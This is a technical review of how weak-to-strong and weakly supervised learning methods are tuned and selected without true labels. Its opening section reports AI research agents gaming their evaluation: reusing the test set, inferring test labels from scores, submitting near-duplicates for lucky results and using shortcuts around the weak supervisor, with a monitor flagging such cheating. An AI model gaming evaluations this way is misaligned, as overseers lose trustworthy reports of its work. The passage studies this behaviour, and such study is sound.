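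Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, which took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. They proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared findings and code. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, almost as good as training on true labels. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate directions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

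The agents' methods can run without true labels, but someone has to choose their many numerical settings. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, scores each training example by a weighted sum of four measures and keeps the top half. Another, with a PGR of 0.68, trains for two epochs on the examples where the supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. A method that reached 0.93 averages 16 seeds and also uses how consistent the student's answers are when the two replies swap places. The agents could compare values for all these settings by the PGR each value produced.

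Submissions were unlimited, so the researchers called their test set a validation set. Wen and colleagues report that limiting submissions suppressed abuse only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same problems appeared. Some agents also used the scores to infer information about the test labels.

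The agent that picked seeds by score and trained each generation on the previous winner combined the two effects of reusing a test set. Some of each winner's advantage was presumably luck, but any real advantage could carry over to the next generation. A supervisor without true labels could train just as many seeds but would not know which to keep. It is unclear how much seed picking contributed to the 0.97.

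The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is about four times the 0.18 in the example with 20 candidates, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. But over hundreds of hours of scored attempts, the agents had far more chances than the human researchers to find settings that suited this dataset.

Agents in other automated projects have behaved similarly. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a team at Arcadia Impact describes an agent that decided its score was mostly noise and then submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, hoping for a lucky result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to mitigate problems such as deception (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of the 39 involved re-running the same model in the hope of a higher score.

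Chen and colleagues say that their best result, out of roughly 150 scored methods, is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". They use a held-out benchmark, which they call a validation set, to choose which leading method to test further, then test that method with an audit not used in the selection. Choosing by benchmark score is legitimate for their purpose because developers could use the same benchmarks when applying the methods, whereas the true labels would be unavailable in weak-to-strong training.

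### What the transfer tests answer

Wen and colleagues also tried two of the agents' methods from the chat task on math and coding. They allowed changes to hyperparameters but did not let anyone add or remove parts of a method.

| Method | PGR on math | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| A method that relies heavily on the strong model's answers before training | 0.75 | Below 0 |

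On coding, the 0.47 was still twice the result of the best human-tuned method. The method in the second row probably failed there because the strong model's initial answers were much less accurate on coding than on math.

These results are good evidence that the best method's success on chat preferences was more than luck on one test set, because lucky agreement with the chat labels would not help a student check math answers. Completely new datasets would have given cleaner evidence, however. The researchers had reserved math and coding for this test because agents had found shortcuts in both that bypassed the weak supervisor. For example, the most common answer to a math problem was often correct. Some shortcuts also worked on the second test sets, so good performance there does not rule out their use. Anthropic reports that the researchers disqualified entries that used such tricks, and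 Wen and colleagues advise testing on entirely new datasets in future.

The transfer tests don't establish whether people could use these methods without true labels. The researchers do not state what guided the hyperparameter tuning on math and coding. If they used the true-label PGR on those tasks, the 0.94 and 0.47 results come from oracle selection, and settings carried over unchanged from the chat task might do worse. Both methods worked on chat preferences and math, but on coding one recovered about half the gap and the other did harm. A supervisor would therefore also need a way to choose between the methods without true labels.

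The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, using a chat preference dataset and Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct and retrains on the revised labels. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, so this did not test the method that reached 0.97. The best of several attempts improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise even before accounting for having picked the best one.

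The researchers found that the strong model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and they suspect that a better way of asking, such as letting it reason first, might have worked. Because they tried only one method with simple prompting, the result doesn't show that the approach fails on larger models, but there is no evidence yet that the gains from this search carry over to them.

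## Hidden validation labels in few-shot, semi-supervised and weakly supervised learning

Three older fields of machine learning aim to train good models with few or no true labels. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labeled set and many unlabeled examples. Few-shot learning uses at most a few dozen labeled examples. Weakly supervised learning replaces human annotation with cheap labels that are often wrong, such as those from keyword rules. In all three fields, researchers had been using far more true labels to choose hyperparameters than their methods were supposed to need. Others then repeated the comparisons without the extra labels. No one seems to have done this as thoroughly for weak-to-strong training.

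### Validation sets larger than training sets

Researchers usually simulate semi-supervised learning by taking a fully labeled dataset and hiding most of the training labels. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* that they often kept all the validation labels. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, has about 7,000 labeled validation images. Many researchers trained on 1,000 labeled images and tuned hyperparameters on all 7,000 validation images, but someone who had only 8,000 labels would use most of them for training.

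Oliver and colleagues rebuilt the main methods on one shared network. They gave each method 1,000 trials of automatic hyperparameter search, and gave the same budget to a baseline that ignored the unlabeled images. Pseudo-labeling trains the network on its own confident predictions. The Π-Model, Mean Teacher and virtual adversarial training all push the network to give stable answers when something small changes, such as random noise in the image. Entropy minimization rewards confident answers. The test errors were:

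| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No unlabeled images | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labeling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-Model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| The same with entropy minimization | 13.13% | 5.35% |

In Oliver and colleagues' experiments, every semi-supervised method helped, but generally by less than earlier papers had reported. One earlier paper reported that the Π-Model reduced the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new experiments, it reduced the error from 20.26% to 16.37%. About 15 of the 19 points of difference between these gains come from the new experiments' better baseline. The networks also differed, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Oliver and colleagues also trained a larger, carefully regularized network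 on the 4,000 labels alone and got an error of 13.4%, close to the best semi-supervised result on the smaller network. Pretraining the smaller network on ImageNet, a large labeled image collection, reduced its error to 12.09%, lower than with any semi-supervised method.

These comparisons still relied on the large validation sets. To see whether smaller, more realistic sets would suffice, Oliver and colleagues scored their SVHN models on random validation sets of different sizes. They could distinguish some methods with 1,000 validation images, as many as in the labeled training set, but not with 100. In a set of 100, a single image changes the score by a full point, while the three best methods differed by only 0.3 points on the test set.

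Oliver and colleagues also compared each method with the Π-Model on each small validation set, because models scored on the same images share some of the sampling error. The random variation was still larger than the differences between methods. On SVHN, using unlabeled images at all gave a gain of 5 to 7 points, which is much easier to detect. In weak-to-strong training, too, the basic gain looks more reliable than the ranking of methods.

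### Choosing a prompt with five examples

A large language model can often do a new task after reading a few solved examples, but its accuracy depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Developers had been using large labeled sets to choose that wording. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) calls this "tuned" few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, developers must use the same few examples both to teach the model the task and to make every choice, including the prompt's wording.

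They tested two ways of choosing a prompt with only those examples. One was cross-validation, which holds out some of the examples, has the model learn from the rest, scores it on the held-out ones, and repeats this until every example has been held out. With five examples, in each of five rounds, the model learns from four and predicts the remaining one.

Minimum description length comes from data compression. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, recording that label takes 1 bit. At a probability of 1/4, it takes 2 bits. A prompt that helps the model predict the labels therefore makes them cheaper to record. To measure this, the experimenter puts the examples in order and has the model predict each one from those before it:

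cross-validation = average of −log p(label i | all the other examples)

description length = average of −log p(label i | the examples before i)

In both cases, Perez and colleagues chose the prompt with the lowest value. Because the order of the examples affects the model's answers, they averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples.

The main test covered 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 wordings for each. It used nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. The prompts chosen by either method were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess.

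Choosing prompts by cross-validation is also risky. For most model sizes, it picked a better-than-average prompt only about 56% of the time, and in about 27% of cases its choice lowered accuracy by around 13%. Using up to 40 labeled examples did not consistently help, at least in the models Perez and colleagues tried, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters. More computation per estimate soon stopped helping, and favoring prompts whose scores varied less made almost no difference.

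Some of the 5 to 7 points are probably luck, because Perez and colleagues seem to have chosen the best prompt using the same test scores they reported for it. That bias doesn't affect the comparison with the average prompt, which the two methods barely beat.

Hyperparameters were no easier to choose. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, finetunes a language model on 32 labeled examples, and its developers had set it up using validation labels. Perez and colleagues considered four stopping points and four values for the share of words hidden from the model in an extra training task, or 16 combinations in all. The average scores over eight language tasks were:

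| How the combination was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 16 on validation labels | 69.4 |
| At random | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Best of 16 on validation labels | 77.2 |

Choosing without validation labels lowered performance by 2–10% depending on the task, and neither selection method did better than a random choice. It also changed how ADAPET ranked against two earlier methods, iPET and PET. ADAPET's published average of 77.3 was above iPET's 76.8 and PET's 74.1, but its average without validation labels was below both. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ADAPET, since Perez and colleagues did not run the same test on the earlier methods. They doubt that such elaborate methods were developed without any validation labels.

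### Combining prompts instead of choosing one

Schick and Schütze, who developed PET, replied in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021) that people may not need to find the best prompt. They wrote 23 prompts for each of three text classification tasks and finetuned a separate model with each prompt, using 10 or 100 labeled examples. Together, the models labeled 1,000 new examples, and a final classifier learned from those labels. This classifier consistently outperformed even the best single-prompt model. Adding nonsense prompts made of random words hardly hurt its performance, even when they outnumbered the good ones. Using four good prompts worked nearly as well as using all 23.

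Schick and Schütze then tried PET on RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks that comes without labeled development or test sets. PET came close to the accuracy of non-expert humans on seven of them. Their choice of configuration still relied on true labels from the three earlier tasks, but they needed no labels from RAFT beyond the few training examples.

They also checked for failed training runs, restarting with a new seed if the model got less than half of its training examples right or gave the same answer to every input. Both checks could be useful in weak-to-strong training, with weak labels replacing true ones in the accuracy check. The checks would detect a student that had learned nothing, but not one that had copied its supervisor's errors. Similarly, combining several students can cancel mistakes that differ between them, but not mistakes they all learned from the same weak labels.

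### Selecting with labels from keyword rules

Weakly supervised learning is closer to weak-to-strong training because the student learns from labels that are partly wrong. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen et al., 2023) tests it on eight English datasets. Four are for sorting texts (for example, news stories by topic), two for identifying how two things in a sentence are related, and two for finding names. For most of the datasets, the weak labels come largely from simple rules. One rule marks a film review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". A majority vote settles conflicts between rules. The resulting labels score between 55% and 81% across the datasets, measured by accuracy or, for finding names, by F1, which penalizes both missed names and false alarms.

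Zhu and colleagues trained the student, a small pretrained language model from 2019 called RoBERTa-base, on the weak labels with five methods. The simplest was ordinary finetuning. Two others use true validation labels during training to weight or correct each weak label. The remaining two train the student further on its own predictions.

They chose the hyperparameters and stopping point in three ways:

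- by performance on a validation set with true labels
- by performance on the same validation set with labels from the rules, which is weak-label validation
- by drawing five sets of hyperparameters at random and using no validation set

For each student, they computed a relative gain over the weak labels:

gain = (student − weak labels) / weak labels

This gain is positive exactly when PGR is positive, as long as the strong ceiling is above the weak labels. With true validation labels, all five methods gave a positive average gain. With weak validation labels, the students barely beat the rules, presumably because validating on weak labels favors students that imitate the rules. They did no better than students with random settings. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these methods do not work without true labels.

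However, the methods needed few true labels for selection. In most cases, a handful was enough to get a student that beat the rules, and the benefit usually leveled off at around 30 examples per class, or about 200 sentences for finding names. In the few-shot experiments, by contrast, a preliminary analysis by Perez and colleagues suggests that it takes several thousand examples to choose better-than-average hyperparameters. The difference may be because candidates trained on wrong labels vary more in quality, which makes the good ones easier to recognize.

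### Training on the validation labels

Someone who has true labels for validation could train on them instead. Zhu and colleagues compared these two uses of the same true labels. They compared COSINE, one of the strongest weakly supervised methods, which used the true labels only for selection, with a model trained only on those labels using one fixed set of hyperparameters.

COSINE did better than LoRA, a light form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights, when there were fewer than five true labels per class. With 10 per class, LoRA beat COSINE on three of the four text classification tasks. On the relation tasks, 10–20 per class were often enough for LoRA to catch up. For named-entity recognition, LoRA needed 50 labeled sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other, and 400 is only 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled examples COSINE learned from.

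Zhu and colleagues trained students on weak labels, used true labels to select settings, and then continued training on the same true labels. This usually helped, even with only five true labels per class. The simplest method gained the most, and after the extra training it matched or beat both of the more elaborate methods they tested on every dataset. Much of the reported progress in weak supervision therefore disappeared once every method could also train on the true labels used to select its settings.

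With 50 true labels per class, or 500 correctly labeled sentences for named entity recognition, the weak labels added little. On six of the eight datasets, the full procedure improved on training with the true labels alone by less than 1%.

Continued training worked best when about half of the true labels agreed with the weak labels from the rules, and performance dropped substantially when more than 70% did. In weak-to-strong training, if a supervisor is right 80% of the time, its labels will match about 80% of a randomly chosen trusted set. The trusted set may then do less to correct the student than its size suggests.

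### How many true labels weak supervision is worth

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, argue that weak supervision looked poor because the benchmark tasks were too easy. Most had few classes of similar size, needed little expert knowledge, and came with labeling rules that could have been better. They measure the value of weak supervision by a crossover point, the number of true labels at which a model trained only on those labels catches up with one that also uses weak labels. A high crossover point means the weak labels save a lot of annotation.

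On six of the older datasets, the results mostly confirmed those of Zhu and colleagues. Harder tasks gave a different picture:

| Task | Crossover point |
|---|---|
| Four of the six older datasets | Fewer than 200 true labels |
| ChemProt (relations between chemicals and proteins), original rules | About 800 |
| ChemProt, improved rules | About 1,600 |
| Banking77 (77 kinds of banking query) | More than 1,000 |
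| Amazon31 (31 product categories) | More than 1,000 |
| Claude9 (unfair terms in online contracts) | Not reached with all 200 available labels |

The two ChemProt figures are for F1, and the improvement in accuracy was smaller. With advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, the researchers improved the rules by changing the keywords and accounting for the distance between the chemical and the protein in the text. Among examples that the rules labeled, the share of correct labels rose from 55% to 63%.

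Rules can also be reused. The researchers machine-translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English and applied existing English rules to them. The crossover point was above 1,000 true labels in both languages, without any new rules.

This reply weakens the claim that a few dozen true labels can usually replace weak supervision. It does not show whether weak supervision works without any true labels, because the weakly supervised models still used true validation labels for early stopping. The rule writers also looked at labeled examples, 250 for Amazon31 and 24 for Claude9, which the crossover points leave out because they count only validation labels. Including those 250 would not change the conclusion for Amazon31, but a supervisor without any true labels could not have developed the rules this way.

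### What changed in practice

Some researchers now design their experiments to avoid this problem. According to Zhu and colleagues, later work on semi-supervised learning dropped the validation set and used the same hyperparameters on every dataset. Newer few-shot language benchmarks either skip detailed tuning or strictly limit the number of validation examples.

In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), Zhang, Mai and colleagues tested semi-supervised learning with modern image models and reached much the same conclusion as Oliver and colleagues. They chose hyperparameters with seven measures that need no labels, most of which depend on how a model's internal features group unlabeled images. They ranked every candidate setting on each measure and took the one with the best average rank. Under this rule, the extra unlabeled images brought little benefit.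 Finetuning a pretrained model on only the few labeled images matched or beat four semi-supervised methods on average across six datasets, each with two amounts of labeled data.

Some recent work still tunes hyperparameters on extra labeled data. Few-shot image classification with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text, usually uses 1 to 16 labeled images per class and a separate validation set. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) calls this the validation-set problem. It cites an earlier finding that leading methods beat a simple linear classifier only when tuned for each task on a large validation set. For a stricter comparison, *Project and Mix* (2026) tunes competing methods on ImageNet and reuses those settings on the other datasets. But *LAMP* (2026) tunes on each dataset separately and states that its labeled validation images do not count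 toward the few-shot budget. For ImageNet, it uses the same 50,000 images to choose parameters and to report accuracy, as earlier published code did. In learning from noisy labels, *CAVA* (2026) describes choosing hyperparameters on a small, cleanly labeled set as standard practice.

Researchers have found the same fault in at least two more fields. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier from positive and unlabeled examples, with no known negatives. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that many of its algorithms still use a validation set with labeled negatives. In partial-label learning, each example comes with several possible labels, one of which should be correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, report that most methods had their hyperparameters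 chosen with fully labeled validation sets. For many of these methods, adding the validation examples to the training data worked better than tuning on them.

Partial-label learning also provides a more encouraging result. Wang and colleagues tried choosing the model whose predictions most often fell within the set of possible labels on held-out examples, which requires no true labels. Across 26 algorithms with one network, selecting the hyperparameters and checkpoint on true validation labels instead improved test accuracy by a median of about 0.8 points when the label sets combined the answers of ten annotators, and about 1.5 points in a noisier version where the correct answer was more often missing (medians calculated from their reported accuracies). Selection without true labels can therefore work well when the available labels rarely exclude the right answer, but a weak supervisor gives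 only one answer, which excludes the right one whenever the supervisor is wrong.

In a 2026 position paper on computer vision, Lao argues that people supervise models in many ways besides labeling. They decide which images to collect, and photographers tend to center a single object. They also decide which image changes a model should ignore. Ignoring left–right flips is reasonable for most objects but harmful for road signs, where a flip can reverse the meaning. Lao examined 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title from a leading vision conference and found that they increasingly depended on models pretrained elsewhere.

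Lao proposes a checklist of six things for authors to disclose, including the source of the pretraining data and how people filtered it. Only one item covers hyperparameters tuned on evaluation data. The paper shows that one family of models did worse on ImageNet after training on more images without a central object, but it does not estimate how much tuning on evaluation data improves results. The concern about pretraining data also applies to weak-to-strong experiments, because the student's pretraining text may contain human answers to similar questions, and withholding validation labels does not remove those answers.

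### Students that already know the task

In the semi-supervised and few-shot experiments, the human labels were correct and there was no weaker supervisor to imitate. These experiments show how hard it is to choose between candidates with few labels, but they provide little evidence about when a student starts to copy a supervisor's errors. Zhu and colleagues studied a setting closer to that problem. Their student could have done much better than the rules, but it was a small model that had to learn each task mostly from the labels it received. In weak-to-strong training, the student is supposed to know much of the task before it sees any weak labels.

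In one experiment, they compared RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 100 billion words, with versions pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million. The versions with little pretraining fit the weak labels faster than the true ones and had trouble beating the rules at any point in training. The fully pretrained model matched the true labels better than the weak ones early on, and only later began to reproduce the rules' mistakes. More capable students may therefore reach a higher peak but also lose more if training continues past it. This fits the finding by Burns and colleagues that early stopping helped more when the student was much stronger than its supervisor.

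Validation on weak labels has worked better in weak-to-strong training than it did with keyword rules. EleutherAI used it to choose checkpoints, and the students beat their supervisor on all 21 datasets. Two possible reasons are the stronger student and the different type of label error. A keyword rule makes the same mistake every time the word appears, so a student can easily learn the mistake. Burns and colleagues found that students copied simple error patterns faster than a real model's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues did not test weak labels from language models, so their results cannot separate these two explanations.

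The way of counting labels that these fields adopted applies more directly. If an experimenter uses 500 true labels to choose a student, the comparison should include a strong model trained on those same 500 labels. A model already capable of much of the task may need very few examples to perform it well, which would make this baseline even harder to beat than it was for RoBERTa-base.

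## Agreement with held-out weak labels

Weak-label validation ranks candidates by agreement, the share of held-out examples on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. It is easy to apply because the supervisor can label any number of examples. Proofs and experiments from research on noisy labels support this method, but most of that research concerns mistakes that a student cannot easily predict, and a student can learn to predict many of a weak model's mistakes.

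### How agreement relates to accuracy

On a yes-or-no task, a student that agrees with the supervisor is right whenever the supervisor is right and wrong whenever the supervisor is wrong. Let e be the supervisor's error rate. Let s be the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gets right, and r the share of the supervisor's errors that the student gets right. Then:

accuracy = (1 − e)s + er

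agreement = (1 − e)s + e(1 − r)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

accuracy = agreement + e(2r − 1)

If the student correctly answers half of the examples its supervisor got wrong, agreement equals accuracy. Agreement overstates accuracy if the student gets fewer of them right and understates it if the student gets more right. With more than two possible answers, the student can also give a different wrong answer from its supervisor's, so 1 − r in the formula for agreement becomes the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies.

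For example, a supervisor might be right 70% of the time, so e = 0.3. Candidate A is right on 90% of the questions the supervisor gets right and on 60% of those it gets wrong. Its accuracy is 0.63 + 0.18 = 81%, and its agreement with the supervisor is 0.63 + 0.12 = 75%. Candidate B is right on 96% of the first group and 20% of the second, so its accuracy is 73.2% and its agreement is 91.2%. Weak-label validation selects B because its agreement is higher, although its accuracy is 7.8 points lower than A's. This difference in accuracy is the selection gap.

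The same algebra gives the condition for ranking two candidates correctly:

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = (agreement of A − agreement of B) + 2e × (r of A − r of B)

In the example, this is −16.2 + 24 = 7.8 points. Agreement ranks two candidates correctly if both correct the same share of the supervisor's errors, or if the one with higher agreement also corrects more of them. Otherwise, the difference in agreement must be larger than the last term. Since r lies between 0 and 1, a difference in agreement of more than 2e guarantees the right order. This threshold is 10 points for a 95% supervisor, which is sometimes useful, but 60 points for a 70% supervisor, and hardly any pair of candidates will differ by that much.

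### Random errors

Now suppose the supervisor's errors are random, so that every label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the question. A student then has no way to do better or worse on the mislabeled questions than on the rest, and s and r both equal its accuracy. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, state the result in terms of error rates. If R is the student's true error rate, its expected error rate against the noisy labels is:

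noisy error = R(1 − 2η) + η

As long as η is below one half, noisy error increases linearly with true error, so the ranking stays the same. If the 70% supervisor's errors were random, a student with A's accuracy would have an expected agreement of 62.4%, and one with B's accuracy would have 59.3%. A perfect student would have 70%, the highest expected agreement possible.

Random errors do make differences harder to see. At η = 0.3, the 7.8-point gap in accuracy shrinks to a 3.1-point gap in agreement. Detecting it as reliably as with true labels takes about six times as many held-out examples (1/0.4²). That may not matter much when weak labels cost almost nothing.

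For c classes, if each wrong label is equally likely, the factor 1 − 2η becomes 1 − cη/(c − 1). With ten classes, the ranking therefore stays the same at any error rate η below 90%. Toner and Storkey checked the formula by training a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 36% of the labels wrong at random. The checkpoints fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

### Errors that depend on the class

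Real labelers confuse some classes more than others. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, cover this case with a weaker guarantee. They assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, and that within each class the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. A perfect classifier then has the highest expected agreement of any classifier, equal to 1 minus the overall error rate of the labels. A candidate that comes close to this maximum must also be close to perfect:

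true error ≤ (highest possible agreement − candidate's agreement) / smallest margin

The margin is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of a wrong one, and the bound uses the smallest margin over all classes and wrong labels.

Weak-label validation selects a perfect classifier if one is among the candidates, but it can rank two imperfect candidates in the wrong order. Suppose the weak labeler assigns 42% of the items in each class to one particular neighboring class and labels the rest correctly. One candidate mistakes 30% of all items for that neighbor, and another mistakes 10% of items for unrelated classes. Their expected agreement with the weak labels is 53.2% and 52.2%, so validation picks the candidate with 70% accuracy over the one with 90%. The first candidate's mistakes lower its agreement only slightly because they often match the labeler's.

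Toner and Storkey found a failure like this with decision trees, which classify by applying a series of simple tests. They trained trees of increasing depth on labels with a 42% rate of these pairwise errors. The depth that scored best on noisy validation labels was 18 points less accurate on true labels than the best depth. They also prove that the only noise that guarantees the right choice for every set of candidates and every dataset is uniform random noise with an error rate low enough that the correct label remains the most common.

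A finite validation set adds sampling error. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 noisy labels, there is at most a 1% chance that a candidate's measured agreement will exceed its expected agreement by more than 4.8 points. They take this as support for small noisy validation sets. But on a two-class task with 30% random errors, 4.8 points of agreement correspond to 12 points of accuracy, and the calculation covers one candidate fixed in advance, not the highest-scoring of many. The bound is useful for spotting a bad run but loose for choosing between two good ones.

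### Better results than the proofs promise

Neural networks have done better under noisy validation than this theory suggests. Toner and Storkey used accuracy on noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training in 60 combinations of dataset and loss function, and compared the results with stopping based on correct labels. The noise included class-dependent errors and errors whose rate varied with the image. In 93% of the combinations, noisy stopping did better than clean stopping or the two ranges of results overlapped. On the dataset where the trees had failed, a network's accuracy on noisy labels peaked at almost the same time as its accuracy on correct labels.

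Overlapping ranges are a lenient test with only three runs per combination. One case passed even though average accuracy was 53.9% with noisy stopping and 75.1% with clean stopping, because the noisy runs varied so much. Clean stopping was also sometimes a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent errors, training to the end beat both kinds of stopping for all six loss functions. Still, most of the pairs were within a percentage point or two of each other, and Toner and Storkey admit that their theory does not explain why.

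Chen and colleagues also used noisy labels to choose among checkpoints on CIFAR-10. With 40% random label errors and ordinary training, the chosen checkpoint reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for the last one. When 40% of the labels in certain classes were swapped for a similar class, such as deer for horse, the chosen checkpoint reached 89.1% and the last one 79.5%. Choosing a checkpoint this way was much better than using the last one, but the selection gap is unknown because there was no clean validation set for comparison.

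They made that comparison on Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. The checkpoint chosen with 14,000 noisy labels reached 69.1% accuracy, and the one chosen with 14,000 correct labels reached 69.0%. The match is more impressive because nobody designed these errors to fit the theorem. But the last checkpoint was only about a point worse in either case, so a poor choice could not have lowered accuracy much.

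Toner and Storkey call label noise class-preserving if, for every input, the most likely noisy label is also the most likely true label. In their experiments, stopping based on noisy held-out labels gave nearly the same results as stopping based on clean ones while the noise was class-preserving. The results differed as soon as it no longer was, which happened at an error rate of 33% on MNIST with class-dependent errors and 90% on a set of clothing images with random errors.

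### A test on medical images

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, measured the selection gap directly. They report three test accuracies for each method: the best over all checkpoints, the accuracy of the checkpoint with the highest noisy validation score, and the average over the last few checkpoints. The results for ordinary training, averaged over three runs, include:

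| Dataset | Label errors | Best checkpoint | Chosen on noisy labels | Last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 20% random | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| PathMNIST | 50% random | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| PathMNIST | 90% random | 13.4% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| PathMNIST | 50% image-dependent | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| PathMNIST | 90% image-dependent | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
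| DRTiD (retina photographs) | Real | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Kaggle DR+ (retina photographs) | Real | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Real | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

Noisy validation got most of the available benefit on PathMNIST when up to half the labels were wrong. When 90% were wrong, it did worse than keeping the last checkpoints. PathMNIST has nine classes, so with random errors, the correct class stops being the most common label once about 89% of labels are wrong. At 90%, the labels probably gave no useful signal for selection.

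The image-dependent errors resemble a weak model's errors less than the name suggests. Ma and colleagues used a trained network to choose a plausible wrong label for each image, but they drew each image's chance of being mislabeled at random. The errors are therefore not concentrated on hard images, whereas a weak model makes most of its mistakes on questions that are hard for it.

DRTiD is probably the closest match to weak-to-strong training. Its noisy labels are community healthcare workers' grades of the severity of an eye disease, and its test labels come from a consensus of experts. With ordinary training, the checkpoint chosen using noisy validation labels was 2 points less accurate than the best checkpoint and 13 points more accurate than the last ones. Across ordinary training and the benchmark's ten special methods, the gap to the best checkpoint ranged from under 1 point to nearly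 12, with a median of 3.8 (calculated from the reported accuracies). On CheXpert, whose training labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports, the median gap was 4.8 points, and for four of the eleven methods the last checkpoints were better than the chosen one.

The benchmark slightly overstates these losses because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck. Even so, the real labels were clearly harder to use for selection than artificial ones with moderate error rates, and one could not tell from the noisy labels alone which datasets and methods would be affected.

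### Why a weak model's errors are worse

A weak supervisor normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same question, so on a question it gets wrong, the most likely weak label is the wrong one. By Toner and Storkey's definition, its errors are not class-preserving on these questions, which make up 30% of the total for the 70% supervisor. A student that answered every question correctly would still agree with this supervisor only 70% of the time, as with random errors, but a student that copied it perfectly would now agree with it 100% of the time.

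Whether this matters in practice depends on how well the student can predict the supervisor's errors. If it can't find any pattern in them, they affect it much as random errors would. Burns and colleagues tested both extremes on SciQ, a set of science questions, using simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features. In one version, the supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels far more often than those labels were correct. In the other version, the weak labels had the same accuracy but random errors, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

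They also combined the two by adding random errors to labels from a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the ones it could learn, so its accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the random errors were added. Comparing the student with held-out weak labels would not show that it had kept the learnable errors, because the held-out labels contain them too.

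In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues stated the supervisor's answer in every prompt and asked the student for its own opinion. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A student that repeats the stated answer would get a perfect score in weak-label validation.

Their ordinary experiments fall between these extremes. With plain training, students agreed with their supervisors at a high rate on every task, and that rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Random errors could not produce this, so the students must have learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. The confidence loss reduces copying further, so agreement fell below the student's true accuracy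 in a few of the cases where the loss worked best. By the identity above, those students correctly answered more than half of the questions their supervisors got wrong.

On the language tasks, larger students generally performed better but agreed less with the weak labels, so weak-label validation would tend to favor the smaller ones. It would also tend to favor plain training over the confidence loss when the supervisor is much weaker than the student, which is when the confidence loss helped most. In both comparisons, one candidate copies many of the supervisor's errors and the other copies few, so the term with r in the ranking condition is large.

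Checkpoints from one training run usually differ less in this respect, at least early on, while the student is still learning what the task is. That may be why weak-label stopping worked fairly well for Burns and colleagues and for EleutherAI, even though weak-label validation failed with Zhu and colleagues' keyword rules. Agreement seems safer for choosing a checkpoint than for choosing a method, but no one seems to have compared the two uses in weak-to-strong training.

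### Choosing the student that disagrees more

If the better students disagree more with their supervisors, perhaps people should select for disagreement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give this idea a theoretical basis. They study tasks with numerical answers, and call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels the misfit. Under certain assumptions, they prove that:

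student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

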